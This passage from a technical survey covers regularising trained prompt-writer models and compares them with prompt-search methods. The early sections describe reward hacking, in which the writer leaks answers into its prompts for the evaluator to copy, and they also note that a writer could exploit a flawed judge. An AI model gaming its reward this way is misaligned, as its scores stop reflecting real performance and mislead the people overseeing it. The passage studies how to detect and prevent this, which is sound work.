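| 7 billion | 28.31% | +3.9 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| 32 billion | 33.57% | +3.1 | +2.8 | +1.3 |
| 72 billion | 35.12% | +5.2 | +5.1 | +1.6 |

With the evaluator from training, the writer without a safeguard looks slightly better than the others. With the largest evaluator, its gain is less than a third of theirs. Each accuracy has a standard error of about one point from the choice of problems. The differences in the first row are therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gap of about 3.5 points in the last row is probably real. The result for the middle evaluator is less certain.

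Copying would produce this pattern. The previous section gave the expected score as $c\,w + (1-c)\,a$, where $c$ is the chance of copying, $w$ is the writer's accuracy and $a$ is the evaluator's own. If the regularised writers never leak, their scores give $a$ for each evaluator, and solving for the first and last rows of the table gives $c$ of about 47% and $w$ of about 33%. The formula then predicts 34.7% for the middle evaluator, close to the measured 34.9%.

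This is a rough fit to three noisy points, and it assumes that all three evaluators copy equally often. Batorski and Swoboda measured accuracy but didn't count the leaks. The estimate is still plausible, because 33% is close to the small evaluator's accuracy with good prompts, and the writer started as a copy of the same model. A larger evaluator that copies these answers is less accurate than it would be if it answered the questions itself.

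Zhou and colleagues' results support this only in part. On MATH-500, the leak penalty raised scores by 0.62 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 1.85 points for one with 72 billion. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school maths problems, the benefit was largest for the smallest model.

### How much tailoring is left

Batorski and Swoboda concede that their safeguards also made the writer adapt less to the observation. Some of their published prompts show this, including one for the sentence "Take care of my cat offers a refreshingly different slice of Asian cinema", which the evaluator had to rate on a five-point scale from "terrible" to "great". The prompt lists the labels, includes an instruction to consider the overall tone and gives three invented examples. Nothing in it is specific to this review, so it could have been used for the whole dataset.

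Another prompt, from the writer trained with swaps, seems to show a trace of answer leaking. The question asks for the length of the longest geometric progression among the whole numbers from 100 to 1,000. The prompt lists some steps and continues, "The highest integer answer is found through these steps to be:". The base prompt follows instead of a number. The small evaluator answered "No", while the largest one found the correct answer, 6. Batorski and Swoboda present this as a good prompt that the small model was too weak to use, but the steps add little beyond restating the question and searching the set.

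### Choosing a swap probability

The published results are too noisy to show which swap probability is best, but 0.1 is a reasonable starting point because it gave consistent results between runs and was enough to remove the weakness with large evaluators on DeepMath. The program should draw once per group, test all the prompts in the group on the same examples and average the scores.

You can estimate the break-even point before a long run by sampling a few hundred prompts from an early version of the writer and testing each on its own observation and on several others from the task. A judge with access to the correct answers can separate the leaking prompts from the clean ones, and the two groups' average scores give $a$ and $b$. If leaking prompts do almost as well as clean ones on other examples, $b$ is small and a higher swap probability won't help much, so a leak judge is the better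 choice. A judge that reads the prompt is also more suitable than ReQueR's probability check on tasks with few possible answers.

A high swap probability largely defeats the purpose of showing the writer an observation. If the estimate is above about one half, it is worth comparing the result with that of a writer that reads only the base prompt. That writer can't leak answers and needs to run only once for the whole task. For classification, it should be a candidate from the start, given its result on SUBJ.

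During training, the most useful numbers are the average score on the original observations and the average score after swaps, kept apart. Swift, a training library that Batorski and Swoboda cite, logs the mean of each reward function separately, so a program can record the two scores and the leak penalty as separate terms. These patterns deserve attention:

| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to try |
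|---|---|---|
| Scores on the original observations rise while scores after swaps fall | Leaks, or advice that is too narrow | Read the highest-scoring prompts, then raise $s$ or add a judge |
| The two scores are nearly equal, and prompts for different inputs look alike | The writer ignores the observation | Lower $s$, or stop showing the observation |
| The judge flags almost nothing, but scores after swaps keep falling | Leaks that the judge misses | Check a sample with a judge that has the correct answers |
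| The judge flags almost every prompt | Leaking has become a habit, and the penalty cancels out within groups | Return to an earlier version of the writer and add swaps |
| Validation accuracy jumps early and then declines | Leaks, as in ReQueR without its penalty | Stop the run and inspect the prompts from the jump |

Scores after swaps are noisy when swaps are rare. With a swap probability of 0.1, a run of 1,000 groups includes only about 100 swapped ones, so it is better to compare averages over many steps than scores from single steps. Testing every prompt with and without a swap on a fixed validation set avoids this problem.

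An occasional test with a larger evaluator is worth running, because the DeepMath leaks did not show up in the scores from the evaluator used in training. A few checkpoints and a few hundred questions are enough, although a test of that size won't detect small differences between writers.

A final test is to shuffle the prompts, so that the evaluator answers each validation question with a prompt written for another question from the same task. If accuracy stays the same, the writer isn't using the observation, and a single prompt for the whole task would take less compute. A large drop means the prompts depend on their observations, but either good tailoring or leaked answers could cause it, so someone still has to read a sample of the prompts to tell which.

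## Constraining the writer and the text of its prompts

Sample swaps and leak judges lower the reward of particular prompts. Other safeguards limit how much training can change the writer, what kind of text it produces, or how long the run lasts, and none of them changes which examples the evaluator answers.

### The KL penalty

The usual way to limit the writer is to charge it for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of itself from before training. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference's distribution over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

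$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid b)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(p \mid b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid b)}\right].$$

It measures how much more likely the writer's own prompts have become. If each of them is now 100 times as likely as under the reference, the divergence is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid b)}[R(p)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

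where the weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The writer that does best under this objective produces prompts with probability

$$\pi^{*}(p \mid b) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid b)\, e^{R(p)/\beta}.$$

If the reference assigns equal probability to the film-review prompts that scored 0.78 and 0.94, then with $\beta = 0.04$ the ideal writer produces the better prompt $e^{0.16/0.04} = e^4 \approx 55$ times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.4$, the ratio is only about 1.5.

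The formula also suggests that the penalty does little to prevent answer leakage. In GPS, a correct answer to a maths question earns one point. With $\beta = 0.04$, a prompt that gains a point can become as common as one that doesn't, even if the reference model was $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times less likely to write the first prompt than the second. "Check that your total is 72" is ordinary English, so the reference model is far more likely to write it than that. Batorski and Swoboda give a single KL weight for their models, so the version without swaps or a judge presumably had the penalty too, and it still leaked answers.

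GRPO changes how much the penalty matters, because the penalty is weighed against advantages rather than raw rewards. When the rewards for a group of prompts differ even slightly, the advantages differ by a point or more, which usually outweighs a penalty of this size. When the rewards are all equal, the advantages are zero and only the penalty affects the update, so it moves the writer back towards the reference.

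### Who uses it, and what it still buys

Published systems disagree about whether the penalty is needed.

| System | KL weight | Other limits on the writer's movement |
|---|---|---|
| PRL | 0.04 | LoRA, small learning rate |
| GPS | 0.04 | LoRA |
| Prompting Policies | Little effect on results | Early stopping |
| RLPE | 0 | LoRA, only 50 steps |
| p1 | 0 | Small learning rate |

Sayana and colleagues, whose method is in the Prompting Policies row, report that performance was not sensitive to the weight. This is the closest thing to a direct test, but they give no scores for the different weights. The other rows differ in too many ways to compare.

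One reason for a penalty is to keep prompts readable. Unreadable prompts were a problem with early writers such as RLPrompt, but they are less of a concern when the writer starts as a fluent model. A prompt from an RLPE run trained with no penalty has five numbered rules in plain English and a separate template for the question. The best p1 prompt asks for a "natural, unfiltered, unstructured, and unedited stream of raw, unoptimized, unpolished, and unformatted thinking", which is oddly worded but clear. Sayana and colleagues credit their starting model's language ability for the clear prompts in all their experiments.

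Staying close to the reference can even hurt performance. Gao and colleagues suggest that training on two well-chosen questions worked because a cleaner signal let the writer move further from its starting point, while noise kept the writer trained on all 30 questions close to where it started. They didn't test whether a penalty would have cancelled the gain.

The penalty may still be useful in two situations. The first is training a general writer such as GPS, which has to handle tasks it never trained on, so drifting would harm it more than a writer that produces one prompt and is then discarded. The second is when the reward comes from a judge model, because a writer that finds a flaw in the judge can keep raising its reward without improving the answers. No one has published a comparison for either case. Trying the penalty with LoRA takes little extra memory, since the original weights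 can serve as the reference and the program needs no second copy of the model.

### A reference that moves

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *StablePrompt*, tried to limit drift without tying the writer to its starting point. They trained the writer with PPO and compared three choices of reference:

- **The writer from the previous step.** Each change stays small, but misleading rewards can still carry the writer a long way over many steps.
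- **The writer from before training.** This prevents long drifts, but Kwon and colleagues argue that it confines the search to prompts the initial model would already write.
- **An anchor model.** This starts as a copy of the initial writer. Every five steps, the program compares the two. If the writer is better by a set margin, the anchor becomes a copy of it. If the writer is worse by another margin, the program resets it to the anchor.

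The comparison covered six classification tasks with 16 training examples per label, using the seven-billion-parameter model Gemma as both writer and evaluator. The individual task scores average 73.9% for the previous step, 75.0% for the initial model and 76.4% for the anchor (the paper prints slightly lower averages for the first two). The anchor was best on four of the six tasks. Instability was clearest on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, where the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 9.0 points for the previous step and 2.2 for the initial model.

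Most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The anchor method also includes the resets, which could help by themselves. The comparison supports a moving reference over a fixed one, but it has no version without a penalty, so it doesn't show that a writer needs either.

Kwon and colleagues also trained a per-sample version, which reads the current question and is rewarded only for the answer to it. It scored 78.7% on OpenBookQA's science questions, compared with 72.2% for a single prompt. The anchor doesn't remove the incentive to solve the question and put the answer in the prompt, so leaked answers could account for some of that gain.

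A later method replaces the fixed penalty with a schedule. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Prompt Tuning via Large Language Models* (2026) first rewards the writer for imitating good reference prompts, then gradually gives more weight to new wording. The method was developed for models that process both images and text.

### Why likely prompts overfit less

Statistical theory gives another reason to stay near a reference. Suppose someone chooses a prompt $p$ before seeing any data, then tests it on $m$ independent examples. Let $\hat L(p)$ be its error rate on those examples and $L(p)$ its true error rate on the task. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the test is too flattering by more than $\varepsilon$:

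$$\Pr\big[L(p) - \hat L(p) > \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

A search considers many prompts and keeps one that did well, so the limit has to hold for all of them at once. The solution is to give each possible prompt a prior probability $P(p)$ in advance, and to allow it a failure chance of $\delta P(p)$. All these chances together add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2} = \delta P(p)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every prompt satisfies

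$$L(p) \le \hat L(p) + \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{P(p)} + \log \frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

The square root bounds the gap between training and true error. It is smaller for prompts with a high prior probability, which a language model can supply. Only a few prompts can be very likely, so one of them is less likely to score well by luck. There are so many unlikely prompts that some will fit a small training set by accident. The bound therefore makes the training scores of natural prompts more trustworthy, but it doesn't imply that these prompts are more accurate.

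PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends this to a distribution $Q$ over prompts:

$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + \log \frac{m}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

Here $L(Q)$ and $\hat L(Q)$ are average errors over prompts drawn from $Q$. If $Q$ is the trained writer and $P$ is the reference, the divergence is the same one as in the KL penalty. For a task-level writer, the penalty therefore limits overfitting in the sense given by the bound. For the bound to hold, the reference must not depend on the data, so it can't be updated when training goes well. The bound also doesn't directly cover a per-sample writer, which produces a new prompt for every input.

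### Tuning a prompt for the bound

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, ran the search method APO for 200 steps to minimise an upper bound of this kind on the error, instead of the training error alone. The task was to decide whether online comments were hate speech, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model.

The prior was the probability that a language model assigned to the prompt when conditioned on an introductory text. That text was either empty, a short hand-written description of the task (the "informative" prior), or a longer text optimised to make prompts from an earlier search more likely. In the last case, the guarantee is valid only if the training error excludes the examples that shaped the prior.

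| Prompt | Prior | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Informative | 0.175 | 0.145 | 0.644 |
| Tuned for accuracy | Informative | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.953 |
| Tuned for the bound | Empty | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.734 |
| Tuned for the bound | Informative | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |
| Tuned for the bound | Optimised | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.587 |

APO tests promising prompts on more examples, so the last column recalculates each bound as if every prompt had been tested on 160.

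The prompt tuned for accuracy is a long question about hatred towards groups, with a list of characteristics and a condition about intent. The one tuned for the bound with the informative prior is "Is this hate speech?" Under that prior, the long prompt had a log probability of −83.3 and the short one −17.4. With 200 examples and $\delta = 0.1$, the simpler formula for a single prompt allows a gap of 46 percentage points for the long prompt and 22 for the short one.

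The long prompt did overfit, with an error rate 5.4 points higher on the test data than on the training data. But the evidence that tuning for the bound helps is weak. The search used only 150 to 300 examples of a single task, and the 95% confidence intervals for the test errors all overlap. Three of the five prompts did better on the test data than on the training data, which can't be an effect of regularisation and suggests chance played a large part. With the empty prior, tuning for the bound gave the highest test error.

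The guarantees are also loose. The best bound allows an error rate of up to 46.8%, while the measured rate was 11.2%. Madras and colleagues note that Akinwande and colleagues (2023) obtained bounds within a few points of the true error on image classification, but with thousands of examples. For now, the bound is more useful as a reason to prefer simple prompts than as a guarantee for any particular prompt.

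That preference also penalizes long prompts. A prompt's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so every added sentence lowers it, however natural the sentence is. Helpful invented examples like PRL's would therefore count heavily against a prompt.

### Limiting length and narrow rules

The PAC-Bayes bound assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that do well on new examples of the training task but fail on harder versions of it. The paper attributes this to rules that build up during a search, each fixing a particular error. For counting objects, "List each item before counting" is a broad rule, while "Count tomatoes as vegetables" only helps when tomatoes appear.

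Their measure of the problem multiplies a prompt's length by the narrowness of its rules:

$$I(p) = |p|_{\text{tok}} \cdot \big(1 - \bar s(p)\big).$$

Here $|p|_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens. A rule's scope is its average relevance, from 0 to 1, over the inputs the prompt should handle, and $\bar s(p)$ is the average scope of the prompt's rules. A prompt of 100 tokens with an average scope of 0.9 scores 10, and one of 300 tokens with an average scope of 0.5 scores 150. The formula barely penalizes a long prompt full of empty advice such as "think carefully", because advice that is relevant to every input scores close to zero.

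TextReg never calculates this number, because scope is hard to measure. It uses a language model to control length and narrowness in three stages:

1. **Filter the critiques.** The model sorts each proposed correction into a general rule, a patch for one case or a change of style, and keeps only the general rules. A list called RuleBank records how often each rule has come up, since a recurring correction is more likely to be general.
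2. **Check the last edit.** If the prompt grew by more than 20%, the model writes advice to shorten it. If the rules seem to have become narrower, it writes advice to generalise them.
3. **Rewrite the prompt.** The filtered critique determines what must change, and the advice from stage 2 affects only how the new prompt expresses it. A necessary rule can therefore stay even if it is long or specialised.

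Fu and colleagues built this on the search method TextGrad. They optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. In one type of puzzle, the evaluator deduces the order of the objects, and in the other, it tracks objects through a series of swaps. They used GPT-4o to revise the prompts, then tested them on four small models that had played no part in the search. Each accuracy is an average over those four models and four searches.

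| Test puzzles | TextGrad | TextGrad with more calls | TextGrad with a length penalty | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 49.8 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 46.1 | 50.1 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 59.4 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 68.4 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 57.7 | 63.6 | 58.6 | 64.1 |

TextReg is best in every row, but it makes 174 calls to GPT-4o per search, while ordinary TextGrad makes 84. When TextGrad could use 180 calls to sample several rewrites and pick one, it closed more than 70% of the gap in three of the four rows. Extra calls can therefore explain most of the gains in those three rows, although Fu and colleagues conclude that they can't. In the fourth, tracking five objects, TextReg stays 5.4 points ahead.

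A plain length penalty helped much less on the tracking puzzles, so a short prompt isn't enough. Results on the seven-object puzzles, averaged over two of the test models, support this. TextGrad's prompt grew from 41 to 351 tokens while accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompt grew to 160 tokens and reached 47.0%. A third method, REVOLVE, ended with a shorter prompt than TextReg's, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%.

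On new puzzles with three objects, TextReg scored about two points lower than TextGrad, so some of the rules it discards help on the original task. TextReg made little difference on arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training ones and most scores were already high. The method also seems to work with a weaker reviser. When every method used a seven-billion-parameter model for all revisions, TextReg came first in three of four comparisons, and its prompts were 57 to 84 tokens long, compared with 448 to 572 for TextGrad.

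### What would carry over to a trained writer

TextReg is designed for searches that repeatedly edit the same prompt. A writer trained with GRPO composes each prompt from scratch, so patches don't pile up in the same way, and it usually receives no critiques to filter. The exception is the system of Sayana and colleagues, whose writer reads stored critiques of earlier prompts. TextReg's first stage would be well suited to filtering out the narrow critiques before they are stored.

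A length penalty is easy to add, but GRPO can make it far stronger than intended. Suppose four prompts are equally accurate and have 100, 110, 120 and 130 tokens. If the reward subtracts a tiny amount per token, their rewards differ only because of length. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the shortest prompt gets an advantage of 1.34 and the longest gets −1.34, however small the penalty was. On a task where many groups tie on accuracy, the writer would mostly learn to be brief. Penalizing only the tokens above a generous limit avoids this, as does leaving out the division.

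A narrow prompt is a problem only for a task-level writer, since a per-sample prompt is supposed to suit one input. A length limit would discourage a rule about tomatoes, but a sample swap wouldn't, because the rule is harmless when no tomatoes appear. The two methods could therefore complement each other, though nobody has published a test of the combination.

### Stopping early

Ending a run early also keeps the writer near its starting point, because each step changes it by a limited amount. RLPE trains for a fixed number of steps, while Sayana and colleagues stop when the validation reward has not improved for ten steps.

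The ten-step rule works well when training has levelled off. If the validation scores vary only at random, there is a $30/40$, or 75%, chance that none of the next ten beats the best of the previous 30. The rule is less reliable when progress is slow. If the writer gains 0.1 points per step but chance moves each validation score up or down by about three points, ten steps add only one point, so a single lucky score can end the run while the writer is still improving. Averaging the scores of several steps, or waiting longer, reduces that risk.

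Searches can be too strict in the same way. Fu and colleagues found that when they rejected any rewrite that lowered validation accuracy on GSM8K, each method accepted at most three of twelve rewrites, and the prompts hardly changed. So they allowed accuracy to drop by up to one percentage point.

The choice of validation examples can matter more than the stopping rule. TextGrad's prompts did better than TextReg's on three-object puzzles but worse with five and seven objects, so a validation set of only three-object puzzles would have favoured TextGrad's prompts. If users will bring harder or different inputs, the validation set needs to include some. Validation of a per-sample writer also needs a check for leaks, because they can raise the validation score too.

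## How trained prompt-writers compare with search and transfer to new models

Training a prompt-writer usually takes far more compute than searching for a prompt. The extra compute can be worthwhile if the writer produces better prompts for the task it was trained on, or if it can write prompts for other tasks and evaluators without more training. Nearly all the published comparisons come from the groups that built the trained writers, and no outside group seems to have repeated them.

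### PRL against other automatic methods

Batorski and colleagues compared PRL with several search methods on seven classification datasets, averaging three runs of each. PRL's mean accuracy was 82.14%, compared with 79.56% for APE, 79.42% for APO, and 80.52% and 81.14% for the two versions of EvoPrompt. PRL came first on five of the seven datasets, although on SUBJ it was only 0.07 points ahead of the next method. Its one-point lead over the better version of EvoPrompt is probably real but small, since the standard error from differences between runs is about 0.4 points.

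Every method used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both to write prompts and to answer. This isolates the effect of the method but handicaps the searches, which could otherwise use any strong model to propose prompts. With this small model proposing prompts, the searches often achieved little. On the film reviews of SST-2, a human-written instruction scored 95.77%, higher than any of the searches.

The results on other tasks were more mixed:

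| Task | PRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising (ROUGE-1) | 42.47 | 44.59 (PromptAgent) |
| Simplifying (SARI) | 52.26 | 50.21 (GRACE) |
| GSM8K, school maths | 86.15% | 86.61% (PromptWizard) |
| MATH500, harder maths | 44.40% | 40.13% (EvoPrompt) |
| DeepMath, difficult maths | 21.58% | 18.63% (EvoPrompt) |
| MedQA, medical questions | 53.34% | 52.26% (GRACE) |

PromptAgent, GRACE and PromptWizard all revise a prompt repeatedly using feedback on its errors. PromptAgent's lead on summarising is clear on ROUGE-1 but shrinks to 0.36 points on ROUGE-L. PRL's lead on simplifying is uncertain because its score had a standard deviation of 3.51 across runs.

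PRL also used more compute than APE and EvoPrompt. It trained for 48 hours on two A100 chips for each task, while the other two ran for ten rounds. If EvoPrompt wrote ten new prompts per round, it tried about 100 in a run, while PRL tried 4,800 in 1,200 training steps. Batorski and colleagues acknowledge that PRL needs more compute, but they did not test whether longer searches would match its results. They also left out GEPA because they consider it a method for systems with several model calls, although it can also optimise a single prompt.

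Picking the best of up to 100 prompts from the untrained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also gave much lower accuracy on SUBJ than PRL did, and adding more prompts soon stopped helping. But that model received no feedback on its prompts, and SUBJ depends on labelling conventions that are hard to infer from the instruction. The test is therefore stronger evidence for using feedback, which a search can also do, than for training.

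PRL's evaluator is also old now, and better prompts may help current models less. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six search methods with eight models on chess puzzles. Only four of the models improved significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from 26.30% to 33.87%, the other three gained about two points each, and no method raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna. One method, which only adds worked examples, lowered Luna's score by 8.5 points. The study included no trained prompt-writer, and better instructions may help little with chess in particular, but the results are a reason not to expect PRL's gains on every newer evaluator.

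### Prompting Policies against GEPA

Sayana and colleagues compared their trained writer with GEPA on three reasoning tasks and on τ-bench, where an agent handles customer requests by calling tools. Both methods started from the same baseline prompt and produced prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Baseline | GEPA | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pronouns | 57.08% | 63.88% | 65.41% |
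| Dyck Languages (errors in nested brackets) | 63.33% | 79.16% | 91.25% |
| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | 52.50% | 67.50% | 90.12% |
| τ-bench, retail | 73.91% | 82.60% | 91.30% |
| τ-bench, airline | 65.27% | 79.16% | 83.33% |

The reasoning tests had fewer than 50 questions each. Even so, the lead over GEPA is statistically significant on Dyck Languages (12 points) and Web of Lies (23 points). On the pronoun task, the lead could easily be due to chance. The retail scores match 17, 19 and 21 successes out of 23, so the trained writer's lead there may be only two requests. On the airline task, a four-point gap would be one request out of 24.

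Sayana and colleagues credit the trained writer's performance on Dyck Languages to its instruction that the evaluator read each bracket from the original input and not rely on the reasoning under review. GEPA's prompt also has the evaluator keep its own record of open brackets, and lists a wrongly copied bracket as a possible error. The two prompts therefore differ partly in emphasis. Adding the stricter instruction to GEPA's prompt would test how much that instruction matters.

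Sayana and colleagues don't state GEPA's budget, which can strongly affect its results. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) tested GEPA with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With 250 model calls, 15 of 21 runs returned the starting prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did, and the average score was 4.8 points higher. GEPA improved on the baseline in all five of Sayana and colleagues' tasks, so its budget can't have been that small, but a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

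### RLPE against GEPA and frontier models

Singhal and colleagues compared RLPE with stronger baselines. They ran GEPA at its highest preset budget and TextGrad with its default settings, using GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite prompts in both. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 write prompts directly from the same records of ten attempted questions that the trained writer received. The evaluator was gpt-oss-20b, and each test set had at least 565 questions.

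| Source of the prompt | Enigmata (logic puzzles) | BBEH (hard reasoning) | PlanBench (stacking blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| The same model after RLPE | **51.6%** | **27.5%** | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | **58.1%** |
| GEPA | Below RLPE | Below RLPE | 50.8% |
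| TextGrad | Below RLPE | Below RLPE | 51.5% |

On Enigmata and BBEH, RLPE's nine-billion-parameter writer beat both frontier models and both searches. The searches had the advantage of picking their best prompt on the whole validation set, whereas RLPE's score is the average of ten unselected prompts. But RLPE had adapted to each benchmark through up to 128,000 evaluator answers, while the frontier models were given only ten questions at a time.

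On PlanBench, RLPE did worse than Claude Opus 5 and both searches, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the choice of test. Singhal and colleagues trained the writer on a version that accepts any valid plan, then tested it on one that accepts only the shortest plans. They changed the rule because the original instructions leave unclear whether extra moves count against a plan. Many of the frontier models' prompts took advantage of that ambiguity with an instruction to unstack every block first.

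Scores on the stricter test were lower by 15.9 points for RLPE, 23.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.3 for Claude Opus 5, even though each model wrote new prompts for it. Adding those points back gives 62.5%, 66.5% and 78.4% on the original version, so RLPE trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by four points on the task it had trained for. The stricter test is clearer, but RLPE's 3.1-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol there doesn't establish that RLPE writes better planning prompts.

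The gains over the baseline also depend on how the evaluator was set up. Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b improves by roughly 10 to 15 points or more when it reasons longer, then ran it at low reasoning effort. They believe prompts work mostly by guiding the reasoning. A user might get some of the same improvement by raising the effort setting, though the outputs would be longer. The comparison between prompt-writers is still fair because every prompt was tested on the same evaluator.

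Training also made the writer better at revising prompts, even though its training did not include revision. Singhal and colleagues gave each model the same ten prompts from the untrained writer, with fresh records of the evaluator's attempts. On Enigmata, RLPE's revisions raised accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5. On BBEH, the gains were almost the same: 4.7 points for RLPE, 4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2 for Claude Opus 5.

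Comparing training with one search method doesn't show how it compares with search in general. Singhal and colleagues found average scores of 0.875 for PrefPO, 0.870 for GEPA and 0.850 for TextGrad over nine reasoning tasks, and the best method varied from task to task. Gao and colleagues found that the ranking of GEPA and trained writers differed between IFBench and competition maths.

Wahi warns that such comparisons also don't separate the effect of the method from the effects of its feedback, the strength of the optimiser and the way researchers count compute. PRL's writer, for instance, learns from one number per prompt, whereas GEPA uses full records of failures. Comparing both kinds of method with the same feedback, labelled data and number of evaluator answers would be more informative than any of these comparisons.

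### New tasks without new training

Search has to start over on every task, so a trained writer that handles new tasks would have an advantage. Singhal and colleagues tested their three trained writers on JustLogic, a task none of the writers had trained on. In JustLogic, the evaluator decides whether a statement follows from a paragraph of premises.

| Source of the prompt | Accuracy on JustLogic |
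|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 48.4% |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 50.0% |
| RLPE, trained on BBEH | 53.0% |
| RLPE, trained on PlanBench | 54.1% |
| RLPE, trained on Enigmata | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.4% |
| TextGrad | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% |
| GEPA | 65.5% |

Training the writers on other tasks raised scores three to four points above the untrained model's. Writers trained on quite different benchmarks performed about equally well, which suggests they learned something general about writing prompts. But GEPA scored 11 points higher than the best writer, far more than chance would explain with 560 test questions.

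GEPA used 4,900 labelled questions to search for prompts and another 490 to choose one, while an RLPE writer is given only ten. GPT-5.6 Sol is the fairer comparison because it was given the same ten records, and it still scored five points higher than the best RLPE writer. Each of the three writers was trained on a single benchmark, and Singhal and colleagues haven't yet tested whether training on several would help. Sayana and colleagues also leave transfer to unseen tasks for future work.

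Batorski and Swoboda designed GPS for new tasks. They trained it on maths, logic and programming, then tested it on PRL's seven classification datasets without training on them. It averaged 78.61% with the leak judge and 77.83% with a swap probability of 0.1, compared with 78.31% for a human-written instruction. APE and PRL, which used labelled data from each dataset, averaged 79.56% and 82.14%.

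The version trained with the judge beat that human instruction on all three datasets with more than two labels, by 6.2 points on TREC, 3.3 on SST-5 and 0.6 on AG News, but lost on all four datasets with two labels. GPS also needs a human-written base prompt as input, so someone who already has a good instruction for a two-label task has little reason to use it.

GPS did better at rewriting text. For simplification, the judge version scored 52.09, almost the same as PRL's 52.26 and well above EvoPrompt's 46.25. For summarising, the version trained with swaps scored 40.03 on ROUGE-1, between EvoPrompt's 39.69 and PRL's 42.47. It is impressive that GPS could match or beat some searches that used examples of these tasks. However, a different version of GPS was best on each task, and a user without labelled data wouldn't know which to choose. The prompt-writer also reads each text, so it may do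 part of the summarising or simplifying itself.

Voting among several answers gives GPS another advantage in these comparisons. Voting can't explain the result on simplification, where it added less than a point to the swap version's score. Because voting often helps with maths, it may matter more on GSM8K, a familiar task for GPS, where GPS scored 87.55% and PRL 86.15%. A fair test would give PRL's prompt the same number of attempts.

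### Moving a finished prompt to another evaluator

A prompt is ordinary text, so anyone can reuse it with another model. Batorski and colleagues ran summarisation prompts developed with Qwen2.5-7B unchanged on Llama-3.1-8B. PRL's prompts had a ROUGE-1 score of 39.38, against 33.33 for a human instruction and 38.73 for EvoPrompt, a search method. With Qwen, PRL had been 9.7 points ahead of the human instruction and 2.8 ahead of EvoPrompt. PRL therefore kept most of its gain over the human instruction but lost most of its lead over EvoPrompt. Standard deviations between runs were two to three points, so the remaining 0.65-point lead could be chance.

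Training a Qwen writer with Llama as the evaluator from the start gave 40.06. This score isn't comparable with the slightly lower one from moving the prompt to Llama. The test conditions must have differed, since the human instruction scored 33.33 with Llama in one experiment and 28.92 in the other.

Sayana and colleagues moved their Dyck Languages prompt from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the smaller Flash-Lite and the larger Pro. The prompt had raised Flash from 63% to 91%, but it raised Flash-Lite only from 42.5% to 47.5% and Pro from 72.5% to 80.0%. The Flash-Lite and Pro scores are consistent with a test of 40 questions, so the gains would be two and three questions. Flash scored higher than Pro with the same prompt, which suggests that much of the prompt's benefit was specific to Flash.

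Studies of prompts found by search cover more models. Lesort and colleagues tried the best chess prompt for each of seven models on the others. Of 49 combinations, 31 improved the score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt found for Jev 1.13, a weak model that picks from a list of legal moves, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%, higher than any of the six searches run directly on DeepSeek had achieved. The prompt found for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five others.

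*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found slightly worse transfer on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Moving optimised prompts among 11 models lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) found better transfer on questions about images. Its prompts from three other models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher on Qwen3.5-4B than a prompt TextGrad had optimised for that model. Running the study's own method on Qwen3.5-4B still gave the best result, 75.0%, which was about two points above the best transferred prompt.

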